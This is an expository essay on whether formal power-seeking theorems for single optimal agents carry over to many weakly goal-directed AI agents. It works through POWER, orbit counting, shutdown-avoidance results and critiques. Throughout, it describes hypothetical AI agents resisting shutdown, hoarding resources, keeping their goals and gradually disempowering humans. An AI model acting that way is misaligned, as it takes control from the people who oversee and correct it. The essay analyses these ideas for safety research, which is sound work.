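# Do power-seeking theorems for a single optimal agent carry over to large populations of weakly goal-directed AI agents?

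## The question and the ideas it rests on

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as staying in operation and holding resources, are useful for most goals, so agents with very different goals tend to pursue them. Over the past decade, a few researchers have formalized parts of this claim in power-seeking theorems. These theorems assume a single agent that always makes the best available choice, in an environment that nobody else alters. The AI agents that companies now deploy are numerous and far from optimal, and they often draw on the same resources.

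An economy might have several thousand software agents working alongside people. One answers a retailer's customers, and another repairs code overnight. Each has an account, a set of permissions and a monthly computing budget, and each slightly favours keeping them. When two ways of finishing a job are equally good but one would close the agent's account, the agent picks the other, say, 55 times in 100 instead of 50. The question is whether anything mathematicians have proved about a single optimal agent applies to this population.

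Pieces of such an economy already exist. In October 2026, developers at an event in Abu Dhabi gave AI agents their own digital wallets, and the agents bought coffee from merchants and paid one another for services, according to Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026). The day's transactions passed $1,000 and the host covered the fees, so the event was closer to a demonstration than a market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes future agents that would do scientific work for different organisations and need a way to pay other agents for resources.

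*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) treats computing credit, access to tasks and permission to use tools as economic goods once their allocation changes what an agent can do later. By this criterion, an account or a budget can matter to a piece of software. In the paper's simulated worlds, six language-model agents each start with 38 units of energy, lose 3 units a day plus a small amount for every model call, and drop out at zero. An agent that earned and received nothing would drop out by the thirteenth of the 25 days, so an agent's balance limits how much it can still do.

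### Agents, rewards and games

In these theorems, an agent is anything that chooses actions. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. A reward function assigns a number to each state and represents the agent's goal, and a policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state.

A Markov decision process (MDP) combines these. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known theorems of the group. It uses finite MDPs and leaves the reward function open, which makes it possible to ask what the best behaviour would be under many different goals.

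The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. A reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*t*. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

Suppose an agent has a computing budget and two options. It can use the budget up now, for a reward of 1 at the next step and nothing afterwards, or keep it, for a reward of 0 at the next step and 1.5 at the step after that. With discount factor γ, the first option is worth γ and the second 1.5γ². With γ = 0.9 the values are 0.9 and 1.215, so the optimal policy keeps the budget; with γ = 0.5 they are 0.5 and 0.375, so it uses the budget up. An agent with these rewards keeps its budget if it is far-sighted enough (γ above 2/3), even though it gets no reward for having the budget itself.

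When several agents act, the result of one agent's action depends on what the others do, so the right model is a game rather than an MDP with fixed probabilities. In a game, each agent has its own strategy (the game theory term for a policy) and its own payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy.

Suppose two agents share a pool of computing time, and each can keep to its allotment or request extra. If both keep to it, each receives a payoff of 3. If only one requests extra, it receives 4 and the other receives 1. If both request extra, their jobs clog the queue and each receives 2. Each agent receives more by requesting extra, whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 2 against 1), so in the only Nash equilibrium both request extra and receive 2. If an administrator removed the option to request extra, both would receive 3.

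That last step has no counterpart with one agent. An extra option never makes a single optimal agent worse off, provided it changes nothing else, because the agent can leave it unused. In a game with several agents, giving everyone an extra option can leave everyone worse off. The power-seeking theorems rely on the link between having more options and being better able to get what one wants, and with several agents that link needs a new argument.

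### Instrumental convergence in words

The thesis is older than the theorems. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) set out an early version. In it, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described drives towards self-protection and acquiring resources that he expected in advanced AI systems of almost any design. His standard example is a chess-playing robot that takes whatever actions are most likely to win it chess games. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, explains that if someone switches the robot off, it plays no more games. Being off is therefore very bad by the robot's own measure, so it acts to prevent that. It also tries to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. None of this depends on the goal being chess. By "drives" Omohundro meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly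 counteracts them, which is a weaker claim than saying they are inevitable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He claims that attaining any of several instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. From this he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

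The thesis claims both that resources would help agents achieve their goals and that agents will pursue resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) calls these claims Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and objects that many writers assume or argue that the first implies the second. The objection is strong for the population of agents in the opening case. An agent might let its account lapse even if keeping it would serve its goal, because it plans badly, because its training discouraged it from holding on to resources, or because other agents have made the account too expensive to keep.

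Bostrom's clearest case also mainly concerns a single agent, a "singleton", which is superintelligent and has no serious rivals. He is much more cautious about agents that compete with others of similar power. They may find that more resources are not worth the investment, and a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything within reach. He adds that these strategic considerations are not well understood and may qualify his examples in important ways.

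He also remarks that programs can copy themselves, so the survival of any particular copy need not matter much to the goal that the copies share. If a company runs a thousand identical agents, closing one account may barely affect their common goal, and the chess robot's reason for resisting the off switch mostly disappears. Closing all thousand accounts would affect the goal much more, so that reason would still apply.

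### Four changes between the theorems and the crowd

Turner and colleagues proved that in many Markov decision processes (MDPs), keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. This counts as seeking power under POWER, their formal measure. Four things have to change before that result applies to the thousands of agents in the opening case.

Moving from one agent to many matters even before the agents interact, because what is true of each agent need not be true of the population, as the example of the thousand copies suggests. It also changes how much power each agent can hope to gain. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney proves versions of the convergence claim for agents that maximise expected utility. He concludes that convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power,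 meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. He thinks convergence may be a poor guide to what agents do in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for that much power and trying to get it is risky.

The environment is no longer fixed, because other agents alter it. This change is separate from the increase in the number of agents. If a thousand agents each had a sealed test environment and their own budget, the theorems would apply to each agent separately. If the agents share a budget, each becomes part of the others' environment. In some of the worlds that Zhang and Shang built, the six agents elect one agent to assign the scarce tasks that earn energy, and its decisions then determine who can get the energy needed to keep acting.

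The question is about weak optimizers, agents whose choices lean only slightly towards whatever serves their goals better. An agent that takes the option-preserving route 55 times in 100 is one example. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to optimal policies, and that in complex environments even learned policies of superhuman quality are rarely optimal. They expected the main conclusions to carry over but did not prove it.

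Weak goal-directedness may not be a fixed trait, though. Omohundro argued that other agents push an agent towards rationality. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles. Competitors have an incentive to find and profit from such inconsistencies until the agent fixes them or runs out of money. Bostrom answered that an agent that does not expect to meet such competitors loses little by being inconsistent, and saves effort. Each argument is sound within its limits. We would need to measure how actively competitors exploit inconsistencies in a real market to know which one applies to AI agents there.

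The fourth change concerns goals. Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by taking a reward function, forming every version that results from swapping which states receive which rewards (its orbit), and counting each version once. They note that developers instead try to specify good goals, but add that versions without bad incentives may be hard to find. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI agents will be close to random, and he allows that such agents might predictably have values that disincline them to seek power.

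So researchers have begun to measure the tendency directly. The benchmark *Instrumental Choices* (2026) measures how often language-model agents protect themselves or acquire resources when the task doesn't strongly push them to. It places agents in realistic file systems, with tools, policies and logs, and varies conditions such as monitoring, the stakes and whether the honest route to finishing the task is blocked. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) studies the effects of training by comparing successive checkpoints of the language model OLMo-3, using a second model to score responses from 0 to 1 for signs of convergent behaviour. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check decides whether an answer earns reward.) Neither approach needs to assume that goals are random. But a measured rate applies to the models and tasks tested,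 while a theorem applies to every case that meets its conditions.

No published theorem appears to make all four changes at once, and studying them one at a time can mislead. In the game of the shared computing pool, the Nash equilibrium gives each agent 2. Two agents that chose at random would reach the four outcomes equally often and average (3 + 4 + 1 + 2)/4 = 2.5. Better optimization therefore makes both agents worse off, an effect that studying a single weak agent would not reveal. The numbers are invented and other payoffs would reverse the result, but the example shows that weak agents in a group need not behave like a weaker version of one strong agent.

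### Three claims about power

The word "power" in lower case has its ordinary meaning, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A person can gain power by acquiring money and lose it by being physically restrained. People who worry about AI agents and power often conflate three claims: that each agent gains power, that AI agents gain power as a group, and that humans lose power.

Each agent can gain power without any human losing it. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza. They all happen to want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would go along with anything another friend suggested. Each friend could therefore bring about any possible order, so all of them have absolute power over the pizza at the same time.

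Something similar can happen with resources when the total grows. Suppose a computing pool has 10,000 units, of which 1,000 AI agents hold 4 each and humans hold the remaining 6,000. A new data centre doubles the pool, leaving each agent with 10 units and humans with 10,000. The agents and the humans can all run more than before, but the humans' share has fallen from 60% to 50%. Their share doesn't matter if they use the computing time to model the weather, but it may be all that matters if they need the time to outbid AI agents for something scarce. The claim that humans lose power therefore has no definite meaning unless we specify what humans want the power for.

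Tarsney accepts that power becomes at least partly rivalrous once agents want different things and will not defer to one another. The single-agent theorems leave open how far one party's gain is then another's loss. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others in their environment, but write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why policies that seek POWER disempower anyone else.

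Humans can also lose when no agent gains. Suppose the pool stays at 10,000 units and 1,000 agents start with 1 unit each, which leaves 9,000 for humans. Companies then deploy 9,000 more agents and cut every agent's allowance to half a unit. Each original agent's holdings are halved, but the total for AI agents rises from 1,000 units to 5,000, and the total for humans falls from 9,000 to 5,000. The companies' decisions caused this entire shift, and no agent sought anything. The 5,000 units also don't automatically give AI agents power as a group. If the agents spend them bidding against one another, they have very little joint ability to bring anything about, despite their large combined holdings.

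## What the single-agent theorems prove

The resources an agent holds indicate only indirectly what it can do. Turner and colleagues measure that ability directly, by averaging how well the agent could do from a given state over many goals it might have.

### How the formula for POWER works

A state has high POWER if an agent starting there could do well under many different reward functions. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, explains POWER using the example of an agent that will receive a goal later but does not yet know which one. A person in that position would earn money, make contacts and learn useful skills, because these help with most goals.

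Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state *s*, for an agent with discount factor γ, as

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here D is a probability distribution over reward functions, R is a reward function drawn from D, and E is the probability-weighted average over D. V_R(s, γ) is the optimal value, which is the discounted reward that the best policy for R collects starting from *s*. The best policy may differ between reward functions, so the formula treats the agent as choosing its policy after it learns its goal.

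The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in *s* and gets that reward whatever it does next. The rewards from the next step onwards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ divides the remaining total by this sum, which gives a weighted average reward per step. POWER is therefore on the same scale as the rewards, and lies between 0 and 1 if they all do. Without this factor, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

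Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent can only stay and collect the same reward at every step. That reward is 1/2 on average, so a dead end has POWER 1/2 for every γ. In a different state, the agent can either stay or move to a second state and stay there. An optimal agent settles wherever the reward is larger. The larger of the two rewards is below *x* with probability *x*², so its average is 2/3, and this state has POWER 2/3 for every γ.

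If the agent could choose among *n* resting places, all one step away, its POWER would be n/(n + 1), which is 3/4 for three places, 4/5 for four and 0.99 for ninety-nine. Each extra place adds less than the one before.

In another state of the same environment, POWER depends on γ. The agent can stay in this state or visit a neighbouring one, but it has to come back from the neighbour on the next step. The state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This is close to 2/3 for a very short-sighted agent, because only the next reward matters and the agent has two to choose from. For a very far-sighted agent it is close to 7/12, or about 0.58, because the agent can spend at most half its time in the neighbour, however good the neighbour is.

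Information-theoretic empowerment is an older measure that, in a deterministic world, simply counts the distinguishable states an agent can reach after a fixed number of steps and takes the logarithm. The number of steps has to be chosen, and Turner and colleagues give a small environment in which the result keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even. POWER uses the discount factor instead of a fixed horizon.

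Harris computed POWER on small grids. On a three-by-three grid, an agent has more POWER in the centre, where every cell is at most two steps away, than in a corner, where the best cell may be four steps away. In a larger maze, a short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at every junction, while a far-sighted agent has the most POWER in a few central cells.

These values are relative, and the absolute differences can be small. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move reliably between two states in one step each way, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells in such a maze differ by at most 0.01. A far-sighted agent loses little by taking a step it can undo. POWER can differ greatly between neighbouring states only when the agent cannot easily undo the step between them, such as letting someone destroy it.

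One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER as the states the other leads to. This definition depends only on where the actions lead, so an agent can seek POWER without representing power internally.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

POWER depends on the distribution D. If the agent's only possible goal is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to compare states that did not depend on one particular choice of D.

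The theorems use orbits. The orbit of a reward function R is the set of goals that result from swapping which states receive which rewards, written {φ·R}, where φ runs through all permutations of the states. The orbit of a distribution over reward functions is defined in the same way, so the theorems cover both a goal we know exactly and one we are unsure about.

Now let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the distribution, such as the POWER of two different states. The statement f₁ ≥most f₂ means that for every D,

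(number of members of D's orbit with f₁ > f₂) ≥ (number of members with f₁ < f₂).

An even split satisfies this inequality, so "most" can mean exactly half. But the inequality has to hold in every orbit, so no choice of starting goal can reverse it. Many of the results add a condition under which the opposite statement, f₁ ≤most f₂, is false, so at least one orbit has a strict majority.

For most distributions, the dead end has less POWER than the state with the temporary neighbour, and for most distributions, that state has less POWER than the one with two resting places. But the full ranking need not hold for most distributions, because the two majorities may be made up of different distributions.

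### Counting goals in Pac-Man

The idea behind the theorems is a count, and a very small case shows how it works. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, reduce the video game Pac-Man to three outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or with an apple. Suppose the agent's goal assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in some order. The orbit then has six members:

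| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Four of the six goals favour survival and two favour death, because the game has two ways to survive and only one way to die. None of the goals rewards survival as such.

We can get the same result without listing every goal. If a goal makes death strictly best, swapping the values it gives to death and the cherry makes the cherry strictly best. Swapping again recovers the original goal, so two different goals never turn into the same one. Each goal that favours death therefore has its own partner that favours survival, which is enough for "most" in the sense defined above.

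Swapping death with the apple gives each goal that favours death a second partner. The two groups of partners do not overlap, since the cherry is best in one and the apple is best in the other. So goals that favour survival outnumber goals that favour death by at least two to one. This result also holds when outcomes tie. If the values are 10, 10 and 0, the orbit has only three members. Death ties for first place in two of them, and both survival outcomes beat it in the third.

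Turner and colleagues proved only the one-to-one version and asked whether several swaps would guarantee a larger majority. Turner and Tadepalli showed that *n* suitable swaps guarantee a majority of at least *n* to one. If Pac-Man had 999 ways to survive and each of the 1,000 outcomes had a different value, death would be best in one of every 1,000 orderings. Turner and Tadepalli also showed that the argument works for some agents that are not optimal, if permuting the values redirects their choices in the right way, a property they call retargetability.

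### From one game to a class of environments

The same reasoning works for whole branches of an environment. Turner and colleagues use an example in which an agent can go left or right. The right branch is a copy of the left branch with one addition: it has a second state where the agent can stay. Let Left(R) and Right(R) be the best values that the agent can get in each branch under the reward function R, and let φ exchange the rewards of each state on the left and its counterpart on the right. If R makes left strictly better, then

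Right(φ·R) ≥ Left(R) > Right(R) ≥ Left(φ·R).

The first inequality holds because every path on the left has a counterpart on the right that carries its rewards after the exchange. The second is the assumption that left is better under R. The third holds because each path on the left now carries the rewards its counterpart had before, and Right(R) was the best value among those counterparts and any additional paths on the right. So right is strictly better under φ·R, and every goal that favours left again has its own partner that favours right.

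Proposition 6.9 is the general version. A visit distribution gives the discounted time a policy spends in each state. Let F_a and F_b be the sets of visit distributions available to an agent after it takes action *a* or action *b*, respectively, in state *s*. Suppose F_a contains a copy of F_b, meaning that some exchange of states in pairs, leaving any other states alone, turns every member of F_b into a member of F_a. The proposition then has two parts, which both hold for every γ from 0 to 1.

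The first part concerns POWER. If the agent cannot return to *s* after taking *b*, then

E[POWER(s_a, γ)] ≥most E[POWER(s_b, γ)],

where s_a and s_b are the states that follow the two actions, and E averages over any randomness in where the actions lead. The second part concerns optimal behaviour. If the agent can get from *s* to the states beyond *a* and *b* only by taking *a*, *b* or an equivalent action in *s*, then

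P(a is optimal in s) ≥most P(b is optimal in s).

For a reward function that we know exactly, each of these probabilities is simply 1 or 0.

If *a* also opens up an extra path that is the unique best path for some goal, both opposite statements are false for γ strictly between 0 and 1. Moving back and forth between two states doesn't count as such a path, because it is never the unique best plan for an agent that could stay in either one. At γ = 0, however, an optimal agent considers only the next reward, so if rewards are independent and come from the same distribution, going left is as likely to be optimal as going right.

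The main weakness of proposition 6.9 is that the two sets of paths it compares have to match step by step. If Pac-Man must walk through a corridor to reach the fruit, but the ghost would kill him immediately, no exchange of states turns the path to his death into one of the paths through the corridor.

Theorem 6.13 avoids this problem by considering only where the agent ends up. It concerns average-optimal policies, which maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited future, so rewards along the way have no weight. A recurrent state distribution (RSD) records the share of its time that a policy spends in each state in the long run. Let X and Y be two sets of RSDs that the agent can bring about from *s*. The theorem has two conditions. X must contain a copy of Y. And the RSDs in X and Y must have no states in common with any RSD outside both sets that is the unique best one for some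 goal. Then

P(some RSD in X is average-optimal) ≥most P(some RSD in Y is average-optimal).

As before, the opposite statement is false if X contains something beyond the copy that is the unique best for some goal.

The result about shutdown follows from this. Designers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. Let Y contain only that state's RSD, and let X contain all the other RSDs within reach. For most reward functions, it is then average-optimal to end up somewhere other than the terminal state, which requires never entering it. In the full Pac-Man game, the agent can reach thousands of other RSDs by moving away from the ghost.

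For a state that the agent can leave, the conclusion is weaker. Under most reward functions, a robot that could idle forever in the middle of a room will not end up doing so, but it may still pass through that spot on its way elsewhere.

The theorem concerns the limiting case γ = 1, and Turner and colleagues extend only the result about POWER to agents that discount the future slightly. Because POWER changes continuously with γ, an action that seeks strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding result for optimal behaviour to future work.

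How close γ must be to 1 depends on the environment. Suppose death gives Pac-Man a reward of 1 at every step from the next one onwards. The best survival outcome gives 1.2 per step, but starts 20 steps later, with no reward before then. Survival gives more total discounted reward only if 1.2γ²⁰ is greater than 1, which requires γ above about 0.991. With γ = 0.99, he goes to the ghost, even though survival would eventually give him 20% more reward at every step, forever.

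The authors also warn that irregular randomness can make the exact symmetry hard to find. If a route on one side fails 1% of the time and its counterpart fails 2%, the two no longer match exactly. The authors expect "almost similar" sets to behave similarly but have not proved it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which calls the framework the Orbital Markov Model, separately disputes the step from these counts to real agents and denies that the theorem supports a prediction of catastrophic behaviour.

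### When seeking POWER is a detour

POWER is an average of optimal values, but this definition does not guarantee that optimal agents seek POWER. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample with uniform rewards and γ = 1. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

A simple layout reproduces these numbers. From a starting point, an agent can go to room A or room B. It can then move from A to B and from B to C, but never back, and it can stay in any room for as long as it likes. From A the agent can reach all three rooms, so if it is extremely far-sighted, the POWER of A is the average of the largest of three numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, which is 3/4. From B it can reach only two rooms, so the POWER of B is 2/3.

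Each room is equally likely to have the largest reward. If A has it, the agent should go to A and stay there. If B or C has it, the agent should go to B first, because going through A would take one more step. Going to A first is therefore right in one case out of three.

The two measures disagree because POWER reflects how much better one option is than another, while the probability of being optimal reflects only how often each option is best. If A is the best room, an agent that went to B can never reach it, whereas if B or C is best, an agent that went to A loses only one step. A rare but large advantage can outweigh a common but small one in an average, but not in a count of goals. The paper describes this as a difference between the mean of optimal values and something like their median.

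This layout also shows why proposition 6.9 requires a relabelling that only swaps states in pairs. Relabelling B as A, C as B and A as C turns every plan that starts with B into a plan that starts with A, but it moves three states in a circle, and no relabelling that only swaps states in pairs has the same effect. If the proposition allowed circular relabellings, its conclusion would be wrong here.

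The disagreement disappears when two actions lead to separate sets of RSDs and one set contains a copy of the other. The action with the larger set then tends both to seek POWER and to be average-optimal. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. Tarsney proves a related limit in his own framework. No instrumentally convergent goal can rank every pair of options, so in many situations convergence does not predict what an agent will do.

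An agent may also give up POWER on purpose. Harris suggests that an agent built to make as many paperclips as possible would first move to states useful for many goals and then use up its options making paperclips. He offers this as a hypothesis that small experiments could test.

### What the theorems leave open about other agents

An MDP has only one decision-maker. A person in the environment appears only in the transition probabilities, as a locked door would, and has no reward function or POWER of their own.

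Suppose an agent moves from a dead end to a state with two resting places, raising its POWER from 1/2 to 2/3. The second resting place could be a spare server that nobody was using, or a server that a person was relying on and now loses access to. The agent's states, actions and transition probabilities can be exactly the same in both cases. If they are, its POWER is also the same, as is everything the theorems imply about the agent. Distinguishing the two cases would require a model of what the person can do before and after the move.

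Turner and colleagues' claim that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense remains a conjecture. Their shutdown result gives it some support, because an agent that prevents people from switching it off takes that option away from them. But the general claim also requires that the agent gains resources that others would otherwise have used. They also state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

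They point to earlier experiments in which researchers had agents minimise or maximise another player's empowerment. Agents that minimised a human player's empowerment behaved as adversaries, and agents that maximised it were helpful. In both cases the agent was optimising its effect on the other player, whereas the conjecture is about agents that would harm others as a side effect of pursuing something else.

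Harris suggested that if a few central cells in his mazes are the most valuable positions for far-sighted agents, several agents might compete for them. He added that experiments with one agent allow no firm conclusion about this.

Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), goes further than the joint paper. Because resources are limited, he expects agents to compete with humans and take their resources if designers give the agents the wrong objectives and instrumental convergence holds for them. He also sketches a future in which thousands of narrow machine-learning systems compete for people's money and attention and become difficult or impossible to remove, until humanity has effectively lost control. He calls this scenario implausibly specific and does not expect it to happen exactly as described. The theorems about optimal policies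 neither support the scenario nor rule it out, because it involves many narrow systems rather than a single optimal agent.

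## From most goals to the agents people build

Turner and colleagues proved that keeping options open is optimal for most goals, in a precise sense of "most". This result predicts the behaviour of an agent that a company deploys only if several more premises hold. The agent must have goals and choose its actions by them. The benefits of power to the agent must outweigh the drawbacks of getting it. The agent's goals must be among the majority for which keeping options open is optimal. And if the prediction is that people lose control of their future, the agent must want far more power than an ordinary job requires.

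In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad calls this last claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some goals to the point where success would permanently disempower humanity. He thinks this is much harder to establish than the claim that power is useful, or even that agents will seek some of it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals may refuse to do something that helps with many of them because it conflicts with others.

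The downsides of seeking power also matter. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow notes that being a billionaire would help him, but he won't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent would face smaller downsides. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's goals. That seems only partly right, since a more capable agent fails less often, which helps under most goals. But the reply hardly applies to the small agents in the opening case, because they are not superintelligent.

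People could lose power to a population of agents without Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. If 1,000 agents each try to keep 0.05% of a region's electricity supply, no agent seeks an extreme amount, but together they seek half the supply. Thorstad argues against a different route, in which an agent seeks enough power to disempower everyone. Showing that people could lose power through many small claims requires separate evidence that the claims add up and that nobody stops them.

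### What random goals predict

Gallow tests the convergence thesis by assuming we know nothing about an agent's goals. He assigns each possible outcome a random score for how well it satisfies the agent. The scores are independent, have the same average, and are equally likely to lie a given distance above or below it. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average score of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

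He proves that if the agent makes only one choice, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. This agrees with the Pac-Man count, where survival is favored only because going right leaves a later choice between the cherry and the apple.

Later choices do create a bias. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. With ten prizes whose scores come from the same distribution, the first is best in one case out of ten, so an agent that expects to choose well later waits in the other nine.

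Keeping one's goals has a similar advantage. Suppose an agent can either keep its goals and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new goals that will make it choose *a*. Keeping its goals allows two outcomes, and changing them leads to a third. If the scores of all three are drawn from the same distribution, the agent does better to keep its goals in two cases out of three.

He also finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. For example, an agent might choose between one action with a certain outcome and two actions that each lead to a coin flip between two other outcomes. If the outcomes' scores follow a normal distribution, the certain action is best about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. Averaging two scores makes extreme values rarer, so a coin flip is less often the best option, and also less often the worst.

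Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or cognitive enhancement. In another example, an agent chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it gets the same choice again. Agents with random goals tend to play, even though each round kills them one time in six, because playing leads to more possible choices. Gallow also notes that other agents tend to force more decisions on us, so a world without humans might offer an agent fewer choices. A world without other AI agents might too, and then the bias towards more choices would give an agent a reason to keep its competitors around.

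Tarsney makes a stronger case for power-seeking by comparing the positions an agent could be in. He describes each position by its lotteries, the probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. His agent, whose goal is random, also maximises expected utility. He assumes that swapping values between outcomes doesn't change how likely a goal is, that every range of goals has some chance of occurring, and that complete indifference has probability zero.

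If position A offers every lottery that B offers and some others, a random agent is more likely to choose A than B. If A extends B's lotteries in every direction, the agent chooses A with probability 1 and will take some risk to get it. For example, an agent that values B at 0.5, A at 0.6 and a failed attempt at 0 will accept a risk of failure of up to one in six. If A is worth only 0.501, the limit is about one in 500. Tarsney proves that the agent prefers the stronger position, but not that it prefers it by much. An agent could prefer a slightly larger computing budget, for example, but not enough to break a rule to get it.

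As Tarsney acknowledges, one real option rarely offers everything another does, because almost every action rules something out. Gallow adds to the difficulty by describing outcomes in enough detail to include the action that led to them, since an agent might care about that too. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might not want to interrupt that work to disempower humanity. On this description, two different actions never lead to the same outcome, so neither can offer all of the other's lotteries. We can still compare the two sets after relabelling outcomes, but Tarsney shows that a random agent need not then be strictly more likely to choose the larger set.

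His proof that no convergent ranking covers every pair of options uses two agents that want different kinds of power. There are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets an agent rule out one outcome and face equal chances of the other nine. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An easy-to-please agent values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, so it gets 1 from the first option and 11/12 from the second. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, so it gets 1/9 and 1/4 respectively.

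Swapping values between outcomes changes neither result. With any goal in its orbit, the first agent prefers to rule out an outcome, and the second prefers to raise one outcome's probability. Agents in a population containing both types would therefore seek different kinds of power, even if they were all perfectly rational. Some would want protection against their worst case, and others influence over one particular outcome.

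### Goals that training leaves open

Developers do not draw goals at random from all possible goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count only goals that make the agent's training behaviour optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent could have learned to want either the coin or the end of the level, since both goals fit the same behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

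Krakovna and Kramar call the set of all reward functions that make the agent's training behaviour optimal the training-compatible goal set. They then consider an agent in a state that it never visited in training, where one action is certain to shut it down. Their result rests on these assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal in training, which a reward function can represent, and acts optimally for it.
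- The goal is a uniformly random draw from the training-compatible goal set.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The agent never visited the shutdown state in training, and cannot get from the new state to any state that it did visit.
- From the new state, the agent can reach at least one recurrent state, which it can keep returning to forever. The discount factor γ is high enough that the expected number of visits to this state, after discounting, is greater than 1.

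Shutdown gives its reward only once in this model, while the agent can collect a recurrent state's reward repeatedly. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, swapping the rewards of shutdown and a recurrent state produces a goal that makes avoiding shutdown optimal. The swap changes rewards only in states that the agent never visited, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal fits the training as well as the old one. If *n* recurrent states meet the condition on γ, there are *n* such swaps, and at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

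With nine recurrent states, that is 90%. If the agent first reaches each of them on its tenth step and can then stay there, γ has to be above about 0.82.

A swap may not preserve the fit with training if the agent could have entered the new region during training but didn't. A large reward there might mean that it should have entered, in which case its training behaviour would no longer be optimal under the new goal. The argument works best when the agent could not reach the new situation until deployment.

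The theorem shows that good behaviour in training doesn't by itself rule out goals that favour avoiding shutdown. But it assumes a uniformly random goal, which means that training teaches the agent nothing about unvisited states beyond what the constraint implies. CoinRun suggests that this is unrealistic. When the coin was moved, the agent behaved wrongly but not randomly, because it carried over a tendency from training. If an agent's goal depends on features such as coins and walls, similar states have similar rewards, and most swaps produce goals that training would be unlikely to instil. Krakovna and Kramar list the random draw among the simplifying assumptions that they would like future work to relax or examine.

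A large population meets unfamiliar situations more often than a single agent does. If each agent meets one every 1,000 days on average, 1,000 agents together meet about one a day. Testing a single agent for a month could easily miss a problem that would appear somewhere in the population within a week.

### Which goals to count

Thorstad's most important objection is that counting goals doesn't tell us how probable they are. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options means that most of the permuted goals favour a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Likewise, an agent that learns values reasonably well from reasonably good training might reliably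 accept shutdown, however many permutations of its goals would lead it not to.

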